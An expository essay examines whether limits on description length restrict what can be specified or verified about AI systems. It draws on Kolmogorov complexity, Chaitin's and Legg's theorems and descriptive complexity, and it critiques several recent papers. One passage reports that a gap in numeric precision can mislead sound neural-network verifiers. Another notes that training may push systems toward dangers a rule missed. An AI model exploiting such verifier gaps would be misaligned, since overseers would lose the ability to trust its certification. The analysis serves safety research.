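# Whether limits on description length restrict what can be specified or verified about an AI system

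## What it means to specify, describe and verify a system

Modern AI systems are far larger than what people write about them. A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a training process adjusts over a great many examples, and a model with ten billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits. People might write a few pages on how such a model should behave, a test report, and perhaps a mathematical proof about some part of it. The main fields that address whether this difference in size limits what anyone can demand of an AI system, or find out about it, are algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, logic, and the theory of software verification.

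The argument that description length limits what can be specified or verified is that a large AI system holds more information than any description an overseer could write or read. Any such description therefore leaves something out, and the omitted part may include the dangerous part. The conclusion is that nobody can fully specify the system or be sure of what it will do.

Much of this is close to arithmetic, but the conclusion depends heavily on the word "fully". A street map omits nearly everything about a city but still shows whether a bridge crosses the river. Anyone drawing a practical conclusion from the argument has to show that the omitted information is relevant to what the overseer cares about, not just that a lot is omitted.

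### The request filter

The request filter is a toy system that reads a 20-bit request and answers either allow or refuse. It must refuse every request that begins with 111.

There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible requests, so a table with one bit per request records everything the filter does. Requests that begin with 111 have 17 remaining bits, so there are 2^17 = 131,072 of them, one eighth of the total. The rule fixes those 131,072 entries and leaves the other 917,504 free. The rule takes one line to write, and 2^917,504 different filters obey it.

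The line states everything the filter must not do, but it fails as a description of any particular filter because it omits seven eighths of the behaviour. Much of the debate depends on whether a description has to capture all of a system's behaviour or only state what the system must not do, so it helps to define the terms. A *specification* is a finite statement of what a system should do or must not do. A *property* is a yes-or-no condition on the system's behaviour, such as refusing everything that begins 111. *Verification* means establishing that a system has a stated property, whether by proof, testing or checking a certificate (extra information that comes with the system and makes the claim easy to check). The *overseer* is the person, program or AI system that does the specifying or verifying.

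*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) likewise treats an AI system simply as a function from inputs to outputs, which is what the table records. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines a property as a set of such functions, and a system has the property if its function belongs to the set. Safety, on this view, concerns what the system does. The definition excludes facts about how the system is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by reading the description.

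### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and *complete* if it approves every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A verifier for the request filter can easily be both by looking up the 131,072 entries that the rule fixes and approving the filter if every one is "refuse".

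Neural network verifiers often have to give up either soundness or completeness to finish in reasonable time, and they usually keep soundness. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, allows three verdicts: the property holds, it fails, or the answer is unknown. The "unknown" verdict reflects incompleteness. One common technique computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce, but may be wider than the true range. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the fault may lie with the network or only with the loose bounds, and the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state.

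The meaning of "false positive" varies across this literature, although the underlying definitions of soundness and completeness agree. In *FAME*, a positive is a certificate, so soundness means no false positives. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a positive is an alarm, so completeness prevents false positives.

Requiring soundness can lead to many more mistakes, even when the objects are small. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers an algorithm that must learn to check step-by-step reasoning, given a finite collection H of candidate checkers. If the algorithm may wrongly approve as well as wrongly reject, the number of mistakes it makes grows only with the logarithm of the size of H. If it must never approve faulty reasoning, then for some collections it must make at least |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of good reasoning. With a million candidates, that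 means nearly a million mistakes in the worst case, instead of roughly 20. The paper notes that some collections allow far fewer.

A proof of soundness also covers only the object in the proof. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier with a sound design may have bugs in its code, and that the resulting false certificates are hard to catch when nobody can find a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the gap between the full-precision network that a verifier analyses and the deployed version, and reports that this gap provably misleads every sound verifier known to its authors. Both problems would remain even if overseers could read and write descriptions of any length.

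### Program length

The plain argument is about the information a system "holds", and Kolmogorov complexity is the usual way to make that idea exact. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a run of ten thousand 1s. A program can print it with a loop, and apart from a fixed overhead it only has to contain the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can produce any number of them. A record of coin tosses almost always has no description much shorter than the record itself.

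So the size of a file is only an upper bound on its complexity. For example, a filter that refuses only the requests beginning 111 has a table of 1,048,576 bits, but a one-line program can generate the whole table. This is a first problem for the plain argument, because a description can be far shorter than its object and still be complete if the object is regular enough.

**Invariance.** K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A Java compiler written in Lisp, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a Lisp description of x. K in Lisp therefore exceeds K in Java by at most the length of the compiler. The same reasoning works in reverse, so the two values differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the pair of languages and not on x. Rao extends this argument from strings to functions, and so to AI systems in the sense above.

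*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the theorem puts no bound on the size of C. In a passage that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces, Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be close to a definite number. If he was right, the constant hardly matters for a file of 160 billion bits, but it can be far larger than the complexity of a one-line rule. Whether the filter's rule takes 10 bits or 200 therefore depends on the language, and Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly call a bare statement of the form K(a) = b not very meaningful. One can safely say that a large random table is more complex than a short rule, but the ranking of two short rules by K depends mostly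 on the choice of language.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each outputs at most one string. So of the 2^n strings of n bits, a fraction smaller than 2^−k have a program shorter than n − k bits. For k = 10, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The same count applies to the filters that obey the rule. There are 2^917,504 of them, so fewer than one in 1,024 has a description shorter than 917,494 bits. Nearly all of them are about as complex as an object with 917,504 free bits can be. This is the best case for the plain argument, but the property these filters share can still be stated in one line.

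Counting arguments show that most strings are incompressible, but they don't show whether a given string is. A training program produces a network from data rather than drawing it at random from all possible tables. If the run is reproducible, the program, the data and the random seed together describe the network completely. That description may be enormous, but the claim that a particular network is incompressible still needs a separate argument.

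Such arguments are hard to find because no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a million-bit program could. With an added loop of, say, a thousand bits, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least two million. The combined program would have 1,001,000 bits, yet it would output a string that, by assumption, no program shorter than two million bits can output, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for an original program of any length, since we can always raise the target complexity.

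Any compression program, such as gzip, can still give an upper bound on K(x), and Grünwald and Vitányi note that for many compressors the bound is good for most strings of interest. But failing to compress a file proves little, since a better compressor may find a pattern the first one missed. Producing a short description of a system shows that it is simple, but there is no comparable way to show that a system is complex, and Chaitin's theorem also limits what a formal theory can prove about how complex it is. This is a problem for the pessimists, whose premise is that the system is complex.

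### Logical language and number of observations

Program length is one measure of how much it takes to describe something, but papers on the limits of verification often shift from it to two others.

Properties differ in the logical language needed to express them. First-order logic can express statements about individual objects using "for every" and "there exists". This is enough to state the filter's rule that, for every request, if the first three bits are 1, the filter refuses it. But it is not enough to state that, in a system with internal states, no sequence of steps, however long, leads from the starting state to a forbidden one. This requirement is about as short in English as the filter's rule, but first-order logic cannot describe chains of arbitrary length, so expressing it requires a stronger language with some form of recursion. Gumbau Mezquita bases part of his case on descriptive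 complexity, the branch of logic founded by Ronald Fagin and Neil Immerman that relates the language needed to express a property to the computational resources needed to check it. Other writers use "descriptive complexity" to mean program length.

The other measure is the number of observations an overseer needs to tell two systems apart. It matters most to an overseer with *black-box access*, who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot read the code or the weights. Gumbau Mezquita models this overseer as having an observation window, which is a set of inputs, and basing the verdict only on how the system behaves on them. Suppose the window covers all but one of the 131,072 requests that begin 111. The overseer cannot distinguish a filter that breaks the rule only by allowing the remaining request from one that obeys the rule. The overseer therefore needs 131,072 queries to be certain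 that a filter has this one-line property, unless they know something more about the filter.

The three measures need not increase together. The program for a filter whose table came from coin tosses is about a million bits longer than the program for a filter that allows everything, yet two queries suffice on average to tell them apart, since each query has an even chance of drawing a refusal from the random filter. If two filters instead differ on a single request, adding about 20 bits to name that request turns a program for one into a program for the other, but a black-box overseer may need over a million queries to find it. A theorem about one of these measures therefore does not automatically apply to another.

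### Complexity of what?

Another mistake is to confuse the complexity of one object with that of another. At least four objects are involved: the system, the property, the proof that the system has the property, and the inputs.

A complex system can have a simple property with a short proof, but the length of the proof depends on how the builder wrote the system. Suppose the filter's code begins with an instruction to refuse any request that starts with 111, and looks up all other requests in a random table of 917,504 bits. An overseer with *white-box access*, who can read the code, can verify the rule from that first instruction without looking at the table. If somebody rewrites the filter as a tangle of logic gates with no separate test for 111, the function and its Kolmogorov complexity stay the same, but the overseer may have no better option than to check all 131,072 requests that start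 with 111.

Even for a short program, a property that is easy to state can be hard to verify. For example, a program of a few lines can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. The program never halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that conjecture, which dates from 1742, went unproved for more than two and a half centuries.

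*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) treats verification one interaction at a time. Each instance is a string that encodes an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should obey. Hasan observes correctly that a simple policy can have a vast number of compliant instances with high Kolmogorov complexity, because the inputs vary so much. But a complex instance need not be hard to check. If the filter read documents of a million bits instead of 20-bit requests, nearly every instance would have a complexity of about a million bits, and checking one would still only require looking at the first three bits of the document and the one-bit answer.

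### Who draws which conclusion

Gumbau Mezquita makes the most sweeping pessimistic argument, that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI system infallibly, completely and with a practical amount of computation. On this account, the same obstacle reappears elsewhere if the system modifies itself or a second AI monitors it. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that the rules of real-world safety contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store. Yao gives a proof sketch but no figure for either quantity, and elsewhere in the paper calls safety "a highly compressible concept". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses older theorems and recent preprints to argue that no general procedure will certify that AI systems act on human values in open-ended use.

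Yao also makes a counting argument. A yes-or-no system with m input bits can compute any of 2^(2^m) functions, so if exactly one of them is safe, the safe fraction is tiny. For the filter, it would be one in 2^1,048,576. But this assumes that safety fixes every entry in the table. The actual rule leaves 917,504 entries free, so the fraction of filters that obey it is one in 2^131,072. That is still tiny, but it hardly matters because nobody has to find a safe filter by choosing at random. A filter that refuses everything is safe, though useless, and takes one instruction to write.

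The pessimists concede more than their titles suggest. Großmann says that the computational results concern the worst case and that narrow, well-specified objectives can be met under restricted conditions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, settle the question for one fixed, finite system. He counts Melo and colleagues as optimists because they proposed in 2025 to confine AI systems to finite designs that are guaranteed to halt. He replies that the guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration the system might turn into. Hasan takes an intermediate position, arguing that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant instance and that each output should therefore come with its own proof. The papers by Hasan, Yao and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints, and their theorems need a closer reading than their abstracts suggest.

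### When the free bits matter

If only the requests beginning 111 are dangerous, the 917,504 free bits are harmless whatever their values, and an overseer loses nothing important by not knowing them.

Suppose instead that one more request, somewhere in the free region, is also dangerous. The one-line rule now misses it, because the overseer did not know to list it. Adding the exception takes only another 20 bits, and a thousand patternless exceptions take at most 20,000 bits, about 2 per cent of the table. Description length becomes the main obstacle only if the dangerous requests are both very numerous and patternless. If a coin toss had decided whether each request was dangerous, the specification would need about a million bits however it was written.

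Human requirements presumably lie somewhere between the one-line rule and the coin tosses, but it is far from clear where. Training or selection, rather than chance, may also determine the free bits. A process that trains or selects filters for some other quality, such as how many requests they allow, will fill the free entries in whatever way scores best, so if the rule has missed a danger, the process will push filters toward it.

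## What a formal theory can prove about a complex system

An overseer worried about what training has put into a filter's free entries may want a mathematical proof that the filter is safe. Every proof belongs to a *formal theory*, a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check each step. The usual example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which seem to suffice for most of contemporary mathematics. Because a program can check proofs, it can also go through all possible proofs in turn and list every theorem. Chaitin used this fact in the 1970s to show that each such theory has a fixed limit and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, although the complexity of nearly all long strings does.

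### Chaitin's theorem

Suppose that a theory proves only true statements, and that a description of the theory and a program for searching its proofs together take 10,000 bits. The search program receives a number n and goes through the proofs in order. When it finds a proof that K(x) > n for some particular string x, it prints x and halts.

When n is 10,030, writing it takes 14 bits, or at most 22 with a marker for where the number ends, so the whole program has about 10,022 bits. If the search succeeds, this program outputs x, and K(x) is at most 10,022. But the theory has proved that K(x) is more than 10,030, and it proves only true statements. The search therefore never succeeds, so the theory contains no such proof. Raising n doesn't help, because even a billion takes only about 41 bits to write.

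Most strings are above the limit. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of 10,050 bits has a program of 10,030 bits or less. So "K(x) > 10,030" is true of almost all of them, but the theory can't prove it for any.

The 10,000-bit figure is only illustrative, but published guesses are not far from it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that the complexity of ZFC might be 5,000 bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for most natural choices of theory and programming language. If so, ordinary mathematics can't prove that a 20-gigabyte model file has a complexity above 12.5 kilobytes. It can't prove this about a record of a million coin tosses either, although anyone who watched the tosses could be practically certain that the record's complexity is far higher.

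The theorem also does not supply an example. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable limit from the theory, but that no single algorithm can produce, for each theory, a string whose complexity exceeds that limit.

### Theorems more complex than their axioms

Chaitin at first drew a much broader conclusion, that axioms containing fewer than t bits of information can't yield theorems containing t bits. He later compared this to weight, saying that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. If that were right, a theorem about a huge AI system would need huge axioms, and the argument from description length would nearly succeed.

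Chaitin's heuristic principle, that a theory can't prove theorems much more complex than itself, is wrong. Salehi (2023) traces its history in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*. Don Fallis pointed out in 1996 that a sound theory has infinitely many theorems, of which only finitely many can be less complex than the theory itself. Salehi gives another counterexample: the statement "if a contradiction holds, then φ" is true whatever φ is, so every theory proves it, even when φ is a patternless formula a million symbols long. By 1992, Chaitin had retreated to the claim that a theory can't prove *that a specific object* is much more complex than the theory, which is his original theorem.

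In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the broad principle by measuring a statement's complexity as its K minus its length. Salehi's example also refutes this version, because putting "if a contradiction holds" in front of φ hardly changes that difference.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, attributes the mistake to confusing the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the object it describes. The sentence "K(x) > n" can be short even when n is enormous. He also denies that the complexity of a set of axioms measures what they can prove. A long, patternless list of equations such as 7 = 7 and 4,102 = 4,102 is complex, but every equation on it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself.

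Raatikainen also argues that the limit in Chaitin's theorem is a poor measure of how strong a theory is. He constructs an admittedly artificial way of numbering programs under which the lowest limit is zero both for very weak arithmetic and for ZFC. The 10,030-bit figure above therefore limits one kind of theorem and doesn't measure the theory's total capacity to reason about large objects.

### Hasan's argument about safety certificates

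Hasan applies Chaitin's theorem to the safety of AI outputs. An instance x consists of an input, an output and a policy, and P(x) = 1 means that the output satisfies the policy. The verifier is a sound formal theory T, which certifies x by proving that P(x) = 1.

The argument then requires compliant instances of high complexity. Hasan's *richness assumption* is that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the m-bit strings are compliant instances. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant instance of each such length has complexity m − d or more.

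Theorem 1 states that, once n is large enough, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof uses Chaitin's search, but the program looks for a statement of this form instead of just "K(x) > n". Corollary 1 states that no fixed sound verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

The theorem is correct, but the corollary doesn't follow from it. To prove "P(x) and K(x) > n", a theory has to prove both halves, and Chaitin's theorem already rules out proving the second, whatever P is. The theorem would still hold if P(x) were "x equals itself", which any theory can prove for every x. By Hasan's own definition, certification requires only a proof of P(x), not a proof that x is complex.

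Whether T can prove P(x) depends on the policy. A property is *decidable* if some program always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer. A theory that includes elementary arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that halts, by setting out its steps. So if compliance is decidable, T can prove P(x) for every compliant x, however complex x is.

The request filter is a counterexample if it can read documents of any length. Both answers comply for the seven eighths of documents that don't begin with 111, and only "refuse" complies for the rest, so 15/16 of all document-answer pairs are compliant. If the policy and the other fixed parts of the encoding take 200 bits, the richness assumption holds with d = 201. The example meets all of Hasan's assumptions, yet a single modest theory certifies every compliant instance, because each proof involves only the document's first three bits and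 the answer.

Hasan's examples of policies include collision avoidance and minimum stopping distance. Checking either one looks like arithmetic when the instance includes the scene and the chosen trajectory, so both policies are presumably also decidable.

Some policies are not decidable. Suppose the system writes programs for servers, and the policy says that a program must never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so every sound theory cannot prove that some compliant programs comply. The corollary is then true, but not because of complexity. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes only a few lines, yet whether it runs forever is still hard to determine. If the policy instead requires a program to run for at least a trillion steps, compliance is decidable, since one can run the program and count its steps.

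Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output. That may save a great deal of searching, but it does not let T prove P(x) for any more instances, because a proof in T can be attached only if one exists.

### Shortest programs and the halting probability

The remaining limit is on proving that a description can't get any shorter. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, calls a program *elegant* if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. He shows that a theory of N bits can't prove a program elegant if it is longer than N + c bits, where c is a constant. The proof again uses a search program, which looks for the first provably elegant program larger than itself, runs it and prints the result. If it found one, the search program would be a smaller program with the same output, so the search must fail.

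*From Philosophy to Program Size* gives the bound as N + 410 characters for a version of the programming language LISP. Only finitely many LISP expressions are that short, so any one theory can prove only finitely many expressions elegant, as *The Limits of Mathematics* points out.

Suppose engineers compress a 20-gigabyte model to one gigabyte without changing what it does. They may well be able to prove that the two versions agree, but not that one gigabyte is the minimum. Likewise, they could not prove that a long specification has no shorter equivalent. Safety cases seem unlikely to need such a proof. An overseer might want one to show that a block of weights has no hidden structure of any kind, but would be better off looking for the particular structures that could do harm.

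Chaitin's *halting probability*, written Ω, leads to a stronger limit. Feed a computer a program whose bits come from coin tosses, and Ω is the probability that the program eventually halts. Each halting program of k bits contributes 2^−k to the total. (For the sum to stay below 1, no valid program may be the beginning of another.)

*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* states that the first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. One can run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt, until the total reaches the number given by the first n digits. If a program of n bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω, so any program of that length still running will never halt.

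Chaitin proves that any program that computes n digits of Ω must have at least about n bits. A program can list a theory's theorems and read off the digits they settle, so a theory of n bits can settle at most n digits plus a constant. In *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, Calude (2002) reports a constant of 15,328 for one machine that Chaitin described in a dialect of LISP. A theory may settle far fewer digits than this bound allows. Calude also describes a universal machine, constructed by Robert Solovay, for which ZFC can't settle even one digit, provided that ZFC's theorems about arithmetic are true.

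This set of facts does need axioms as long as the facts themselves. But an overseer checking one AI system doesn't need to know which of all possible programs halt, and even a large batch of halting questions can be answered with little information. Chaitin shows that knowing how many of N programs halt is enough to find out which ones do, because one can run them all until that many have stopped. For a million programs, that number fits in 20 bits, whereas recording each answer separately would take a million. However, the last program to halt may take longer than any computer will ever run, so a very short description can be complete but unusable in practice.

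### Legg's theorem on predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a result that comes closer to a limit on verifying AI systems. A predictor, as Legg uses the term, reads an infinite sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next. It has unlimited time and memory, and it *learns* the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every predictor fails on some sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding the opposite of the bit it predicts, which makes every prediction wrong. The program needs only a copy of the predictor and a short loop. If the loop takes 100 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits fails on a sequence of complexity at most 1,100. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also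 shows that a predictor only slightly larger than n bits can learn all of these sequences.

Legg then repeats Chaitin's search. For a given n, a program searches a theory's proofs for one that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and prints that predictor. The search program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, but the predictor it prints must have about n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof. Legg estimates that this limit applies once n is on the order of 1,000. Predictors of this power exist, but past that point nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

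Unlike Hasan's Theorem 1, this result concerns a claim only about what a system does, not about how complex it is. The proof works because the claim is short to state but only complex systems can satisfy it. Many demanding specifications lack that combination. For example, only a complex filter can satisfy a specification made of a million verdicts chosen by coin toss, but a program that searches for such a filter would have to contain all million verdicts, so the contradiction does not arise. Proving that a filter complies only requires comparing its table of verdicts with the specification's.

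The combination is also impossible for a property that a short program can decide. Another short program could use the first to test all candidate systems in order and print the first one that passes, and this second program would be a short description of that system. So if a short program can decide whether a system is safe, and safe systems exist, at least one of them is simple. That system may be useless, like the filter that refuses everything.

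Legg's theorem matters less in practice than the summary "predictors of complex sequences must be complex" suggests. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that consists of a patternless string followed by zeros, however complex the string. A predictor has to be complex only if it must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, or certain individual sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg shows that a single small predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take some 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. The small predictor is itself far too slow to use, but its existence shows that the theorem depends on sequences that Legg calls practically impossible to compute, which no AI system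 will encounter in its training data.

Legg extends the result to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to earn rewards and must predict those rewards to choose well. An overseer therefore can't expect a proof that an agent will succeed in every computable environment up to a high complexity. But the theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the agent never takes a certain kind of action.

### The 175-gigabyte theorem

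A more practical version of the argument concerns the length of the theorem. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a future in which a mathematical theory defines alignment and people prove the statement "this system is fully aligned". He warns that the theorem would probably be enormous, and estimates 175 gigabytes or more for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters.

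Leike's figure is one byte per parameter, which is reasonable if the theorem has to list the weights. But the parameter count is not the model's Kolmogorov complexity, and a theorem could instead identify the network by its training program, data and random seed. Anyone using that theorem would have to reason about the whole training run. A much smaller network with the same behaviour might also exist, but nobody can count on finding it.

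A theorem's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to prove. Suppose a GPT-3-sized model replaces the random table in the filter whose first instruction refuses every request beginning 111. The theorem that this combined system obeys the rule is at least 175 gigabytes long if it spells out the weights, but its proof is still only a few lines. One can prove that the combination refuses those requests for any model M, and then substitute the 175 gigabytes for M. A person couldn't read the resulting theorem, but a computer that reads a gigabyte per second could read it in about three minutes.

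This works because a small part of the system enforces the rule. If the rule concerns how the model answers ordinary requests, the proof has to deal with the weights and may be long. Leike mentions two further difficulties that seem more serious than the length of the theorem. The first is that the specification of human values would itself be fuzzy, perhaps another neural network with its own faults. The second is that GPT-3 has roughly 10^10,000 possible inputs. Each input takes only about four kilobytes to write down, and a 175-gigabyte theorem needs only a few more words to cover every input, but there are too many inputs to check one by one.

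Leike expects that verification might end up looking like interpretability research, in which people work out what every neuron does and use that understanding to write "a much more compact proof". The proof's length would then depend on how much regularity they found in the weights, which they could not predict from the parameter count or Chaitin's theorem.

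## How the language of a safety property sets the cost of checking it

The length of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to check, as the Goldbach program shows. Descriptive complexity, in the logician's sense, instead measures difficulty by the language needed to state the property. Some of these languages correspond exactly to limits on time or memory. Gumbau Mezquita uses this correspondence to argue that checking the properties that matter most in a general AI system would take more time or memory than overseers have.

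### Reachability in a small graph

Suppose a system has five states, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in state 1 and can step from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 back to 1, and 4 to 5. State 5 is forbidden. The system is safe because it cycles through 1, 2 and 3 forever. Logicians call a finite set of elements with relations between them, such as these states and steps, a finite *structure*.

First-order logic can state that 5 is one step from 1, or two steps away with some state x in between. For this graph, a sentence covering up to four steps is enough, since a route that never repeats a state has at most four. Bigger graphs need longer sentences. No single first-order sentence works for graphs of every size, because a sentence with a fixed number of quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") can only follow connections over a limited distance. It can't distinguish one huge ring, with the start and the forbidden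 state far apart on it, from two huge rings, one containing the start and the other the forbidden state.

*Least fixed-point logic* adds the missing recursion. It can define the reachable states as the smallest set that contains the start state and every state one step from a member. An algorithm can compute this set by starting with 1, adding 2, then adding 3, and stopping when a round adds nothing new. The set only grows, so there are at most as many rounds as states. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved that, on finite structures whose elements come in a fixed order, this logic expresses exactly the properties in *P*, which are those an algorithm can check in polynomial time, for example in n² or n³ steps for an input of size n.

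*Partial fixed-point logic* also lets a rule remove elements from the set. A set drawn from n elements may go through as many as 2^n stages before it settles or starts to repeat. An algorithm only has to store the current stage and a counter, so it needs little memory but may need exponential time. On ordered finite structures, this logic expresses exactly the properties in *PSPACE*, which are those an algorithm can check with polynomial memory.

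A sentence of *existential second-order logic* begins "there exists a set (or relation) such that" and continues in first-order logic. Ronald Fagin showed that this logic expresses exactly the properties in *NP*, the class in which every correct "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita mistakenly matches NP to second-order logic as a whole, which probably covers a larger class.

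The safety of the five-state system has this form: there exists a set of states that contains the start, that no step leaves, and that does not contain the forbidden state. States 1, 2 and 3 form such a set, a certificate that programmers call an *invariant*. Checking it takes only first-order logic, so an overseer who is given an invariant can use a weaker language than one who has to work out which states are reachable.

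These results measure running time against the size of a structure that lists every state. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n states, so a method that is fast relative to the list may be far too slow relative to the size of the machine. Checking the request filter's rule against the table takes 131,072 lookups, but if the filter is given as a circuit of logic gates that reads m bits, every known method of checking the same rule takes time exponential in m in the worst case. The language of the property therefore determines how long checking takes only once we know how the system is described.

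### Theorems about all programs and all structures

Gumbau Mezquita combines this ladder of languages with four older theorems. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. The rule about requests beginning 111 is an example. For any program M, we can build a filter that runs M and then allows every request. This filter breaks the rule if M halts, but obeys it if M runs forever, because it then never allows anything. An algorithm that could check every filter could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible. An overseer can still check many individual filters, and can reject this one because it starts with an unexplained M.

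Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 apply to any consistent formal theory that includes elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a theory can neither prove nor refute some statements about numbers, and it can't prove its own consistency. For example, suppose a filter searches through the proofs of ZFC for a contradiction and allows a forbidden request only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the filter is safe, but ZFC can't prove that the filter is safe.

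The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem shows that if an infinite structure satisfies a set of first-order axioms, so do structures of every larger infinite size. Any first-order axioms for the natural numbers therefore also hold in structures with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, a program that really runs forever might count as halting after one of these extra numbers of steps. Second-order axioms can rule out every structure except the natural numbers, but second-order logic has no complete proof system.

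This dilemma restricts anyone verifying a general AI system less than Gumbau Mezquita suggests when he presents it as inescapable. A first-order proof holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and the ordinary numbers are one of those structures, so whatever the theory proves about a program is true of the actual program. The extra structures only leave some true statements without a proof, which Gödel's theorem already implies. He also writes that first-order logic does not contain Peano arithmetic, although the usual version of Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory.

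Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that hold in every finite structure. For any program M, a first-order sentence can describe a complete run of M as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The first row holds the input, every row follows from the one before it, and in some row M has halted. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation holds in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed all the sentences that hold in every finite structure could therefore be used to list the programs that run forever, which no algorithm can do.

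### From the theorems to a deployed system

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier has to cover either infinitely many cases or finitely many. Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule out the first. For the second, he argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and *tractable* (always finishing in polynomial time). Verification is PSPACE-hard in the worst case for one fixed environment, and undecidable across all finite environments.

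The undecidability result depends on there being no upper limit on size. A data centre with a fixed amount of storage can hold only finitely many different programs, so checking whether every system it could hold is safe involves a finite number of cases. There are too many to check in practice, but the question is still decidable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general method that works for every first-order sentence. A particular sentence may have an easy proof that covers all sizes. For example, if a filter's first instruction is to refuse any document beginning with 111, it is easy to prove that the filter refuses all such documents, whatever their length.

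The PSPACE half relies on a premise that Gumbau Mezquita does not prove. His theorem assumes that the agent's way of rewriting its own code requires partial fixed-point logic, and he asserts elsewhere that general alignment specifications "inherently require" it. He argues that they do because they involve unbounded recursion, but reachability also involves unbounded recursion and needs only least fixed-point logic. On ordered finite structures, a property that needs partial rather than least fixed-point logic is in PSPACE but not in P, so proving the premise would solve a major open problem by showing that P and PSPACE differ.

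His hardness claim also covers the worst case over specifications. Checking arbitrarily long and complex first-order specifications is PSPACE-hard even on a fixed structure with two elements. A sentence such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z..." works like a game between two players, and the number of moves grows with the sentence. This hardness is therefore not specific to self-improving agents, and an overseer with a short specification may never encounter it.

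The claim that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure if P ≠ PSPACE contains a smaller mistake. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some running times, such as n^(log₂ n), are longer than polynomial but shorter than exponential. For n = 64, n^(log₂ n) is about 69 billion steps, whereas 2^n is about 18 billion billion. Ruling out every sub-exponential procedure requires a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which many researchers also believe. P ≠ PSPACE is enough to support the claim that no verifier is sound, complete and tractable.

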